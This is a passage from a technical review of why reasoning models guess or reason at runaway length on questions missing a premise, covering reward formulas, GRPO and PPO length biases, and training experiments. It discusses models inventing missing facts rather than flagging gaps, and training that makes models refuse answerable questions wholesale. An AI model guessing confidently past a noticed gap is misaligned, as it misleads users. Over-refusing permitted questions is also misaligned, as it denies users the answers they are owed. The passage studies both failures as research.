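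The questions differ too. Fan and colleagues' figures cover only school problems and bare formulas, where the gap is easy to see. Gu and colleagues also used questions on history, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis from AbstentionBench. The medical questions omit facts about a patient, and some models almost never abstained on them in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests. A doctor can usually name a most likely diagnosis from incomplete notes, so a model may treat missing details as a normal part of the task.

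Gu and colleagues told the judge in its prompt that the question lacked necessary information, which could make it too ready to report a detection. The human check may have undercounted detections, because annotators were told to give a negative label to responses that assumed unstated conditions, which would include traces where the model notes a gap and then fills it. The judge agreed with the annotators on 95.67% of 300 responses, but agreement doesn't rule out a bias that both share. There is also no detection rate for answerable questions, so false alarms are unmeasured here too.

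### What remains a failure to detect

Some faults go unnoticed because the question looks familiar. One of Gu and colleagues' examples is a question about how likely it is that three points are all closer to one another than the radius of a circle. The question doesn't specify how the points are chosen or how distance is measured. Before training, the model assumed a standard competition set-up, used the symmetry of the circle and began calculating.

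As it did so, its next-token predictions were seldom very uncertain. Gu and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible. The average was 0.26 before training and 0.67 for a model trained to abstain. They conclude that the untrained model was overconfident about the missing premises. That seems right for this example, but the averages are weak evidence for it because routine calculation is more predictable than an explanation of what is missing.

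Other faults go unnoticed because the model doesn't look for them. Telling Qwen3 in the prompt to check for missing information before solving raised its detection rate from 52.9% to 72.8%, and the distilled model's rate from 45.3% to 56.5%. The instruction added no mathematical knowledge, so the models must already have been able to find many of the faults they had overlooked.

The prompt also raised the share of the faults they found that the models acted on, from about 40% to over 90% for both. This suggests that much of the original gap between finding a fault and acting on it arose because the models didn't treat abstention as an acceptable answer.

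Even with a warning or training, models still miss some faults. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3 to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The trained model acted on 99% of the faults it detected, but it abstained on only 72.4% of the unanswerable questions because it detected the fault in only 72.9% of them.

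## Why a reward for correct final answers favours carrying on

When a model notices a missing premise and guesses anyway, it does so partly because outcome-based training rewards only correct answers, which is a common explanation. The length of the traces also depends on how the training algorithm treats long responses, and the failure to abstain also depends on which questions the training set contains.

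### A small chance beats none

Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and every other response earns 0. If a guess has probability p of being right, its average reward is

1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward for short factual questions as giving zero for both a wrong answer and an expression of uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1, a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, which is more than abstaining earns.

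Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never a model's best response to a binary grader, whatever the model believes about which answers are right. A binary grader gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. As an example of guessing, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about a 0.3% chance of being right, so under binary grading even a random guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

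Their argument is mainly about the public tests that developers compete on. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". But the same arithmetic applies to a training reward like R1's.

Strictly, the result doesn't cover unanswerable questions, because the definition requires at least one response to score 1. If the grader accepts no answer, guessing and abstaining both earn 0, so a model gains nothing by abstaining. But a model can seldom be certain that no answer will be accepted. If it assigns a 10% chance to the question being sound, and a 20% chance to answering correctly in that case, the expected score for guessing is again 0.02.

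Expected reward also explains some of the length. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025), developers commonly leave future rewards undiscounted, so a correct answer receives the same reward after 20,000 tokens as after 200. If further reasoning raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, it increases the expected reward no matter how many tokens it uses within the limit. A discount of 0.01% per token would cut the reward for an answer 5,000 tokens later by about 39%.

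However, this argument doesn't explain traces that never end. A response that runs out of tokens earns 0, which is less than a guess earns on average, so a model that maximised expected reward would guess shortly before the limit. The reward therefore explains R1's invented price for Kyle's book better than it explains a trace still going at 10,000 tokens.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes some guesses a bad bet. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A guess then earns on average

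p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Guessing pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of a guess with a 2% chance | Value of a guess with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.96 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.92 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.80 | −1.00 |

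The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state how confident the model must be to answer. A training reward can set such a threshold implicitly. *TIAR* (2026) points out that with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of success is below 50%, however hard the question is.

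Penalising wrong answers to discourage guessing can also produce runaway traces. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) studied training under a strict token limit, where running out of tokens scores 0, the same as abstaining. If a wrong answer scores −1 and fewer than half of the submitted answers to a problem are right, training on average makes running out of tokens more likely. In their experiments with two Qwen models, the penalty led to more cut-off responses, fewer correct answers and longer traces than the plain binary reward did.

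Chen and Li also give a good reason for using the binary reward: a model learns to solve hard problems by attempting them. In their simplified mathematical model of training, a solver starts by attempting 25% of problems and gets 20% of those attempts right. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it gradually stops attempting anything, and its success rate stalls at about 31%. If it starts by attempting 50%, it recovers and eventually solves everything. Under the binary reward, it recovers from either starting point.

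### What a question with no answer teaches

Expected reward shows which behaviour scores best, but what a model learns depends on how the algorithm turns scores into changes. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares rollouts on the same question. It gives rollout i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

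Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Fatemi and colleagues show that if k of N rollouts are right and the rewards are 1 and 0, the advantage is √((N − k)/k) for a right answer and −√(k/(N − k)) for a wrong one. For groups of 16, the size DeepSeek used, these formulas give the following values.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each other rollout |
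|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Suppose the question about James's sprints is used in training without the 60 metres, and the grader accepts no answer. In one rollout the model says that the sprint length is missing, in another it guesses 540 metres, and in a third it runs to the token limit. All 16 rollouts earn 0, so the mean and every advantage are 0, and the model learns nothing about stopping.

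The result is worse if the damaged question keeps its old answer, as it would if someone lost a sentence while copying the problem. A rollout that happens to assume 60 metres then earns a reward of 1. If no other rollout earns it, that rollout's advantage is +3.87, while the rollout that correctly abstained gets −0.26.

Some training systems remove questions on which every rollout fails. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, drops any group whose rewards are all equal and replaces it with another question. Developers have practical reasons to drop such groups, which use up computing power and are common in hard training sets. Ordinary GRPO found at least one correct answer in 16 tries on only about 35% of the hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026). But the filter doesn't distinguish questions that have no answer from questions that are too hard for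 the model, so it would discard both.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists newer methods that do learn from groups with equal rewards, for example by using the model's uncertainty about each token. These methods avoid wasting rollouts, but they still give the model no signal that abstaining was right.

The habit of carrying on must therefore come mainly from problems that have an answer. If each rollout has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. When exactly one rollout succeeds, its advantage is 15 times as large in magnitude as each failure's. A rollout that stopped because the problem seemed incomplete would be one of the failures.

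Giving no reward for stopping is fair on a sound problem, because the model should have carried on. But a model that sees thousands of such problems, and none where stopping is right, could learn to dismiss the thought that "the problem doesn't say" and keep going. Most of the training signal comes from problems where persistence is rewarded fairly often. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when a model's success rate on a problem is between 20% and 80%, at least 83% of groups of sampled answers contain both right and wrong ones.

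This would explain why the early doubts in R1's traces so rarely end in abstention. It also fits Shi and colleagues' finding that models abstain less after outcome-based training. But the link to particular rollouts is an inference. Testing it would mean following rollouts that express doubt during training and checking whether training favours the ones that carry on over the ones that stop.

### Dividing the penalty by length

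None of this requires a guess to be long. Some of the extra length may come from GRPO's formula, which divides each rollout's advantage by its number of tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of this division. If half the group is right, each advantage is +1 or −1, and each token gets the weight below.

| Response | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
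|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong | −0.002 | −0.0002 |

A wrong response of 5,000 tokens is penalised a tenth as much per token as one of 500. Training favours shorter responses when the answer is correct and longer ones when it is wrong.

Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response also has more tokens to penalise. The total penalty is indeed the same, since 500 × 0.002 and 5,000 × 0.0002 both equal 1, but the bias remains at the point where a model either stops or continues. Suppose two rollouts share their first 499 tokens. One then ends with a wrong answer, while the other writes "Wait" and reaches a wrong answer 4,500 tokens later. The token that ends the short response gets a penalty of 0.002, and "Wait" gets only 0.0002, so the update favours "Wait" over ending even though both led to wrong answers. Dividing by the same constant for both responses would penalise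 the two choices equally.

Fatemi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about GRPO in a different way. They prove that when a response has a negative advantage, making its final token less likely reduces the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. But this is true of every token in the response, including "Wait", so it can't favour length by itself. The preference for length comes from the unequal weights.

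To test their explanation, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation from GRPO, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems with each algorithm. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Once the reward was improving more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. So the formula caused some of the growth, while some came with learning to solve problems. Because they removed both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect was due to dividing by length.

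In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) varied which responses a model learned from. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from a few given ones. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned only from its correct responses, its correct and wrong responses stayed similar in length. When it also learned to avoid its wrong responses, the wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer, as they did under GRPO.

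Learning from wrong answers also raised accuracy from 53.6% to 65.9%, although it lowered the accuracy of a smaller model. Leaving wrong answers out of training to shorten traces could therefore reduce accuracy. Samineni and colleagues blame the way GRPO spreads the penalty over the tokens, but they compared training with and without wrong answers and did not test different ways of spreading the penalty.

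### Why long failures have a lower loss in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate, at each token, the reward still to come, rather than comparing rollouts with each other. A response gets a negative advantage when it turns out worse than the estimate. PPO can therefore penalise responses to a question that the model always gets wrong, which GRPO can't.

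Fatemi and colleagues work out how this affects response length. They assume that only the last token earns a reward, r, that future rewards are undiscounted, and that V changes by no more than a small amount ε from one token to the next. They write R for r − V at the last token and assume R has the same sign as r. They also assume the algorithm averages the loss over all T tokens.

Each token has a prediction error δ. Before the end of the response, it is just the change in V from one token to the next, and at the last token it is R. The advantage of token t adds up this error and the later ones, multiplying by λ for each step into the future:

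Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

A usual value of λ is 0.95. The final error R counts in full for the last token, λ times as much for the one before, and so on. Summed over a long response, its contribution is

R(1 + λ + λ² + …) ≈ R/(1 − λ).

This total hardly depends on length. The loss is proportional to minus the average advantage, which gives

average loss ∝ −R / (T(1 − λ)) + an error of at most about ε/(1 − λ).

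With λ = 0.95, 1/(1 − λ) is 20. If every response earns −0.5 and V is still 0, then R = −0.5 and the average loss, ignoring the error, is 10/T. This is 0.02 for 500 tokens and 0.002 for 5,000, so a longer failure has a lower loss. For a correct answer with R = 1, the loss is −0.04 at 500 tokens and −0.004 at 5,000, so the shorter answer has the lower loss.

The penalty also falls almost entirely on the end of the response. If λ = 0.95 and V is flat, a token 100 places before the end gets 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the penalty on the last token. Training then discourages the ending but has little effect on most of the trace. λ in effect discounts a future penalty, so a model can reduce it by putting off the answer. When λ = 1, the main term of the loss is −R at any length, but errors in V can add up over the response and make training unstable.

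The formula divides by T because it averages over the response, as GRPO does. PPO's original objective doesn't include this division, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations they checked.

The assumption about the sign of R is the most doubtful. After many failures, V should learn to predict −0.5, and then R is 0 and the preference for length disappears. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty on changes to V keeps it between 0 and the true reward. The penalty would slow changes in V, but it compares V with its own previous values, so it isn't clear why V would never reach −0.5. The preference for length is probably strongest early in training.

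The error term could also matter. If ε is 0.001, the error could be as large as 0.02, which equals the whole effect at 500 tokens. This is a worst case, because rises and falls in V largely cancel out.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the prediction on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. They trained it using PPO, with a 20,000-token context limit, on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve even after many attempts. Every response therefore earned −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell.

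Since every response earned the same reward, the reward can't have favoured the long ones. This is good evidence that training can lengthen traces without any success to reinforce. The close match between length and loss is less informative than the paper suggests. With the same penalty on every response and a loss averaged over tokens, the loss tends to fall whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause. Repeating the run with a constant divisor would show whether the averaging made the responses longer.

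The four problems were answerable but too hard. If no response ever succeeds, the algorithm treats a hard problem the same way as an unanswerable one. Training on an unanswerable question could therefore make traces longer under PPO, but would have no direct effect under GRPO. The rewards in these PPO experiments also discouraged abstention. A wrong answer in the required box earned −0.5, but a response with no boxed answer earned −1, so a plain statement that information was missing would have been penalised twice as much as a wrong guess.

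When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four unsolved problems, its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was 0, so only a penalty for moving away from the original model still influenced training, and they suggest that short responses incur less of this penalty. Many later training runs drop the penalty, so such questions would provide no training signal.

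The derivation also predicts that responses get shorter when the model succeeds, and they did. After PPO training on eight competition problems, the same model's average response on a 500-problem test fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%.

### How much the formulas explain

DAPO, a later algorithm, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a 5,000-token failure gets the same penalty as one in a 500-token failure. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares this with GRPO's division.

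GRPO's loss, which divides by response length, left wrong responses much longer than right ones when used to train one small Qwen3 model. A small model distilled from R1 trained without this problem, probably because its response lengths varied less, and dividing by length has little effect when responses are about equally long. Among rollouts on the same question, the standard deviation of length was 110% of the mean for the Qwen3 model and 45% for the distilled one.

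Even when the algorithm doesn't favour long failures, a reward that ignores length can leave traces longer than is useful. With DAPO's division and no penalty for length, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote over 12,000 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME and got 19.5% right. With a length penalty, it wrote about 6,600 and got 24.7% right.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the length bias has little effect in GRPO because contributions from right and wrong responses roughly balance. In GSPO, a related algorithm with the same division, they say correct responses dominate because the algorithm ignores more of the tokens in wrong ones, so the preference for short correct answers prevails. When they trained one vision-language model with each algorithm under the same settings, responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.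 Cancelling the division in GSPO made the responses of two other models 1.5 to 1.6 times as long.

They state the balance in GRPO but don't measure it separately. It is plausible, since the advantages in each group add up to zero. But we can infer little from it about unanswerable questions. If right answers get shorter and wrong ones get longer, the average length may hardly change while failing traces keep growing, and a model facing an unanswerable question is in much the same position as one that keeps failing.

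*R²PO* (2026) reports the average lengths of correct and wrong answers to 100 school problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. This 5% increase is small and, with so few problems, could be due to chance.

The task also affects whether training lengthens responses. Much depends on whether longer reasoning helps the model earn the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shortened responses almost to nothing, apparently because the model could earn the reward without reasoning. When Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics to the training data, responses under GSPO went from shrinking to growing.

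### Telling the causes apart

A reward that favours persistence, an algorithm that penalises long failures lightly, and a training set without unanswerable questions could each contribute to runaway traces. These causes call for different changes, and a given change should affect each one differently.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Expected result on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer costs no more than abstaining | Charge for wrong answers | Fewer guesses, but perhaps more cut-off traces |
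| Long failures get a smaller penalty per token | Divide by a constant | Shorter traces, but about as many guesses |
| Training contains no unanswerable questions | Add some and reward abstention on them | More replies that say what is missing |

Adding unanswerable questions without changing the reward would do nothing under GRPO, because every rollout would still earn 0. Credit for abstention alone would teach a model to abstain when a problem is too hard for it, but would give it no practice at finding a missing premise. *KARL* (2026) reports that models given this credit can start abstaining on every question, after which all rewards are equal again and learning stops.

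Distilled models such as s1.1 learned by copying responses rather than from a reward, so studying them can't separate these causes. That takes experiments that start from the same model and change only one of the reward, the algorithm or the questions.

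## Training experiments that test the reward explanation

If rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to keep reasoning, a model trained that way should abstain less on unanswerable questions than it did before the training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* attributes reasoning models' poor abstention to their reasoning training, but it infers this from already trained models, which usually differ in more than the reward.

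The best test compares two training runs that differ in only one respect. Comparing a single model before and after training is weaker evidence, since training can change a model in ways unrelated to what is rewarded. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) shows how large these side effects can be. Its control runs used the same prompts, settings and random seed as a GRPO run and differed only in the reward. Rewarding correct answers raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 78.7%, while random rewards lowered it to 47.7%, even though they favour no particular behaviour. Each control was a single run.

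### Training on correct answers alone

Shi and colleagues ran the central experiment in May 2025 on four small models: two instruct models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) and two without instruction training (Qwen2.5-7B and the math model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B). They trained each model with PPO for 200 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

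After this training, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On the word problems by Sun and colleagues, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%, and the rates of the other three models ended at 0% or 1%.

The researchers then repeated the training after replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones from SUM, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. In each cell below, the first figure is from training on sound problems alone and the second is from training on the mixture.

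| Model | Word problems refused | SUM problems refused | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

The two runs for each model differed only in the replaced problems and the reward attached to them, and for the three larger models the gap is far too large to be chance. But ordinary training caused only 22 points of the 77-point gap for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the word problems. The model refused only 30% of these problems before training, and the other run added the remaining 55 points. Averaged over the three test sets, no model started above about 20%, so ordinary training had little abstention to remove.

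The size of the loss is also uncertain for Llama. The paper's table lists refusal rates of 0% or 1% after training on sound problems, but the text describing its training curves reports an average of 20% to 25%.

The scoring makes the loss harder to interpret. Every training question carried the "I don't know" instruction, but in the run on sound problems the model was never rewarded for following it, so it may have learned to ignore that one instruction. The test counted only the exact phrase, so an explanation of what was missing would have scored as a failure both before and after training. Having a judge read the replies would show whether such explanations also became rarer.

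A similar doubt applies to the most striking result, which came from factual questions such as the one about where all aliens are. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 9% of these questions after training on sound problems and 99% after training on the mixture, although all the added problems were mathematical. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But all 1,032 questions were unanswerable, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would have scored just as well. The accuracy figures rule out such blanket refusal only for mathematics.

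### Why the smallest model did not respond

The 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but at 30% it refused about 90% of the unanswerable test questions. Its accuracy on sound problems stayed at about 49%. The model could therefore learn to tell the two kinds apart, so an inability to do so doesn't explain the failure at 10%.

A likely reason is that abstaining didn't increase the model's average reward early in training. Suppose the model can't yet tell which problems are unanswerable and solves half of the answerable ones. The table gives its average reward per question under two simple policies.

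| Share of unanswerable problems | Always answers | Always says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

At 10%, a model that abstains more or less at random loses far more reward on the sound problems than it gains on the others, so training pushes it back towards answering before it has learned when to abstain. At 30%, abstaining at random and always answering earn nearly the same reward, so the model has more time to learn. The larger models may have needed less help because they were quicker to recognise the unanswerable problems.

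### Changing only the reward

The mixture changed both the questions and the reward, so it can't show which mattered. *TruthRL* (2025) keeps the questions the same and compares two rewards under GRPO. Both give −1 for a wrong answer, but the first gives −1 for abstaining and the second gives 0. Abstention quickly fell to almost nothing with the first reward but stayed at a meaningful level with the second. This is better evidence about the reward than any comparison of a model with an earlier version of itself. However, the paper tests factual knowledge, so its results concern facts the model lacks rather than premises the question omits.

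Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied how well abstention paid. Take a wrong answer as worth 0, and let r be the value of a correct answer and b the value of "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p earns more on average by answering when

p × r > b.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and grade-school mathematics problems. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering and saying "I don't know" should earn the same average reward when "I don't know" is worth about 70% of a correct answer. When the reward for "I don't know" was below that level, no run ended with the model refusing nearly everything. When it was far enough above that level, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of the test problems, even though it had been able to solve most problems of this kind.

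All of these problems had answers, so the experiment did not test whether the model can detect a missing premise. It does show that the same small model can end up answering or refusing depending on the reward for each. With an ordinary correctness reward, b is 0, which always favors answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect across several models and datasets, with changes to the abstention reward directly trading off wrong answers against accuracy.

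### Following one model through its training stages

Developers rarely publish the intermediate versions of a model, but the Allen Institute for AI published them for Tülu 3, a series built on Llama 3.1. The base model first learned to imitate example replies through supervised fine-tuning, then learned to prefer the better of two replies through direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage was reinforcement learning with PPO on mathematics and on instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested every version on AbstentionBench.

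| Version | 8B: abstention | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Abstention fell during the reinforcement learning stage, as the reward explanation predicts, but only by two points for the smaller model and one for the larger. Each model was trained only once, so drops this small could be random variation between runs.

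These experiments are also weak evidence that the reward does little harm, because this stage hardly changed the models, raising accuracy by a point at most. The outcome-based training behind R1 raised its score on a hard competition by 62 points, and much more training of this kind could do much more harm.

Abstention dropped more sharply than the averages show on questions whose context lacks a needed detail, which include the stripped school problems. The drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training that rewarded correct answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, increased abstention on other kinds of question almost cancelled this drop in the average. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples the model imitated included few questions with missing details. If that is right, a model can stop asking for missing information simply because its training examples rarely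 show anyone doing so.

This counts against blaming reinforcement learning alone, which may not even be the main cause of Tülu's runaway reasoning on missing-premise questions. Leaving unanswerable questions out of the training set could do harm at either stage, because the model would have no examples of abstaining to imitate during supervised fine-tuning and would get no reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning.

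In a later series, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct through the same three stages and scores the model's factual claims. DPO increased refusals, and reinforcement learning then raised the share of supported claims. These results don't fully match the earlier pattern, but they don't conflict with it, because they measure factual reliability, which can improve while abstention on missing premises gets worse.

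### Fifty responses from R1

Fan and colleagues tested whether distillation can pass the behaviour on by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's responses to 50 bare formulas with undefined variables. They then gave it intact and damaged GSM8K problems. After training, the model wrote longer responses to both and abstained less. It also wrote more on damaged problems than on intact ones, which it had not done before.

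They call overthinking "contagious", but the training examples could explain the result. In their own tests, R1 abstained on 3 of the 50 formulas (6%) and averaged 4,757 tokens per formula. If the training responses were typical, Qwen was trained on nearly 240,000 tokens of reasoning about undefined expressions, and about 47 of the 50 responses ended without abstaining. A model that imitates such examples will write at length and then guess. The small number of examples needed is notable, as is the transfer from formulas to stories about sprints and bakeries, but any model trained on bad examples might behave this way.

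The contagion claim would be more interesting if the habit also spread through examples that don't display it. Training Qwen on 50 of R1's responses to well-posed school problems would test this. Another useful control would be to train it on 50 short replies to the same formulas, each asking what the letters stand for. If this made Qwen abstain more and write less, the content of the examples would matter more than their source.

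The larger distilled models, s1.1 and the distilled Llama, abstained much less often than the models they came from, even though their training responses presumably dealt mostly with sound problems. Bad examples may therefore be sufficient but not necessary, although these models were also trained on far more text than 50 responses.

Copying can't explain why a student model loops more than its teacher. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, counted how often models repeated one passage at least 20 times while solving AIME problems. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter student did this in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, did so in 4%. Adding randomness to the decoding removed most of the loops, but the student's responses were still longer than its teacher's.

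They blame errors in learning, and give a simple model of how these could cause loops. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher restates an earlier fact with probability p and otherwise takes the right next step. If the student can't tell the right step from n − 1 others that look just as plausible, the best it can do is give each of the n steps a probability of

(1 − p) / n,

while restating keeps its probability p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher takes the right step 70% of the time, but the student gives it only 14%. Since restating is now the student's most likely move, greedy decoding chooses it every time the same choice comes up.

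An unanswerable question may be an extreme case, because no step leads to an answer but the model can always restate the question. This could help explain why the Qwen model distilled from R1 averaged 12,911 tokens on the bare formulas, nearly three times as many as R1. Pipis and colleagues did not test unanswerable questions, but they found that most models looped more on harder problems. Runaway reasoning in a small student model may therefore result as much from poor imitation of R1 as from the effects of R1's reward.

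### Whether the reward changes trace length

Shi and colleagues measured refusal and accuracy but not length. They also set λ to 1 in PPO. At that value, the main term of the length bias that Fatemi and colleagues derived no longer depends on length, so these settings would have been a poor test of that bias.

Correctness rewards often lengthen responses to well-posed problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the median training response of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, while the share of responses without a valid final answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%. Most of the early responses without a valid answer were probably incomplete or badly formatted, but a response that said only that a premise was missing would also have been counted as invalid and received a reward of −1.

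Reinforcement learning can also shorten responses. According to *GRPO-VPS* (2026), a Gemma model's responses grew longer during training, while those of Qwen's mathematical models shrank. The Gemma model's answers were very short at first and the Qwen models' were repetitive, so the change in length depends on the model's initial responses as well as the reward.

The best evidence about unanswerable questions comes from training that reverses the behaviour. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, the simple training that rewarded abstention used GRPO with no reward term for length, but trace length still changed. These are the average response lengths in tokens.

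| Model | Unanswerable | Answerable | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B distilled from R1, before | 2,606 | 1,687 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-14B distilled from R1, after | 1,765 | 1,770 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, before | 2,839 | 2,659 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, after | 1,200 | 1,694 | 0.7 |

After training, the distilled model's responses to unanswerable questions were no longer extra long, while its responses to answerable questions got slightly longer, so the training didn't just shorten everything. Qwen3's responses got shorter on both kinds of question, but more so on the unanswerable ones. Gu and colleagues trained each model only once, and not all of the questions were matched pairs, but both models' responses to unanswerable questions got shorter relative to their responses to answerable ones.

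A model that abstains can stop reasoning once it finds the gap in the question, so more abstention should shorten traces on average. GRPO's division by length may also have helped, because it favours short successes and a quick abstention counted as a success here.

Tsvilodub and colleagues found a weaker effect when they trained four smaller reasoning models with a similar reward. Abstention improved, but the average trace on unanswerable questions shrank only from 1,261 tokens to 1,170, while the average on answerable questions rose from 1,055 to 1,068. The gap between the two fell by about half, from 206 tokens to 102. Their prompt already told the models to stop as soon as they found something missing, which probably left less for the training to change.

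### The verdict on cause

Outcome-based training lowers abstention in small open models. It did so in all four models that Shi and colleagues trained, and the runs that changed only the reward make it hard to attribute the drop to training in general. The evidence for larger models is weaker. Abstention fell by only one point in Tülu's 70-billion-parameter model, and the 2026 experiment on models with 14 and 30 billion parameters reproduced only the increase from rewarding abstention. That increase doesn't show what caused low abstention, because rewarding abstention also raised it far above its starting level in a model that had never been good at it.

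The evidence that this training causes runaway traces on unanswerable questions is weaker still. Gu and colleagues show that a reward for abstention can shorten these traces, as we would expect if the lack of one had helped make them long. But these models had already gone through reasoning training, and none of these experiments measured the length ratio before and after training on correct answers alone. Anyone repeating the run on sound problems could easily measure this by saving the model at intervals and testing each version on the same matched pairs.

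Fan and colleagues also hypothesize that developers put too little restraint on length during reinforcement learning, and that this allows reward hacking, in which models try excessive reasoning to reach correct answers. The shorter traces in the table above show that the gap can be closed without a length penalty, though the lack of one may still have contributed to it. "Reward hacking" seems the wrong name, because it normally means getting a reward without doing the intended task. A model that reasons for too long but solves a well-posed problem has done the task, though inefficiently. On an unanswerable question outside training, there is no reward to get, and the model is applying a habit that was rewarded on other problems.

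## Retraining a model to stop and say what is missing

Rewarding abstention on unanswerable questions makes models abstain more often. But a poorly chosen reward can also teach a model to refuse answerable questions, or to abstain only after wasting thousands of tokens. The designer has to decide how many training questions should be unanswerable, how much to reward abstaining, how much to penalize abstaining wrongly, and whether to reward the reasoning trace as well as the final reply.

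### How many questions to make unanswerable

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on example replies and then with GRPO on problems from SUM, about 30% of them unanswerable. The trained model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable test questions, compared with 4.4% for a version trained without unanswerable questions. But it did worse on answerable questions. It got 57.2% of them right and wrongly abstained on 20.4%, while the other version got 67.5% right and wrongly abstained on 0.5%.

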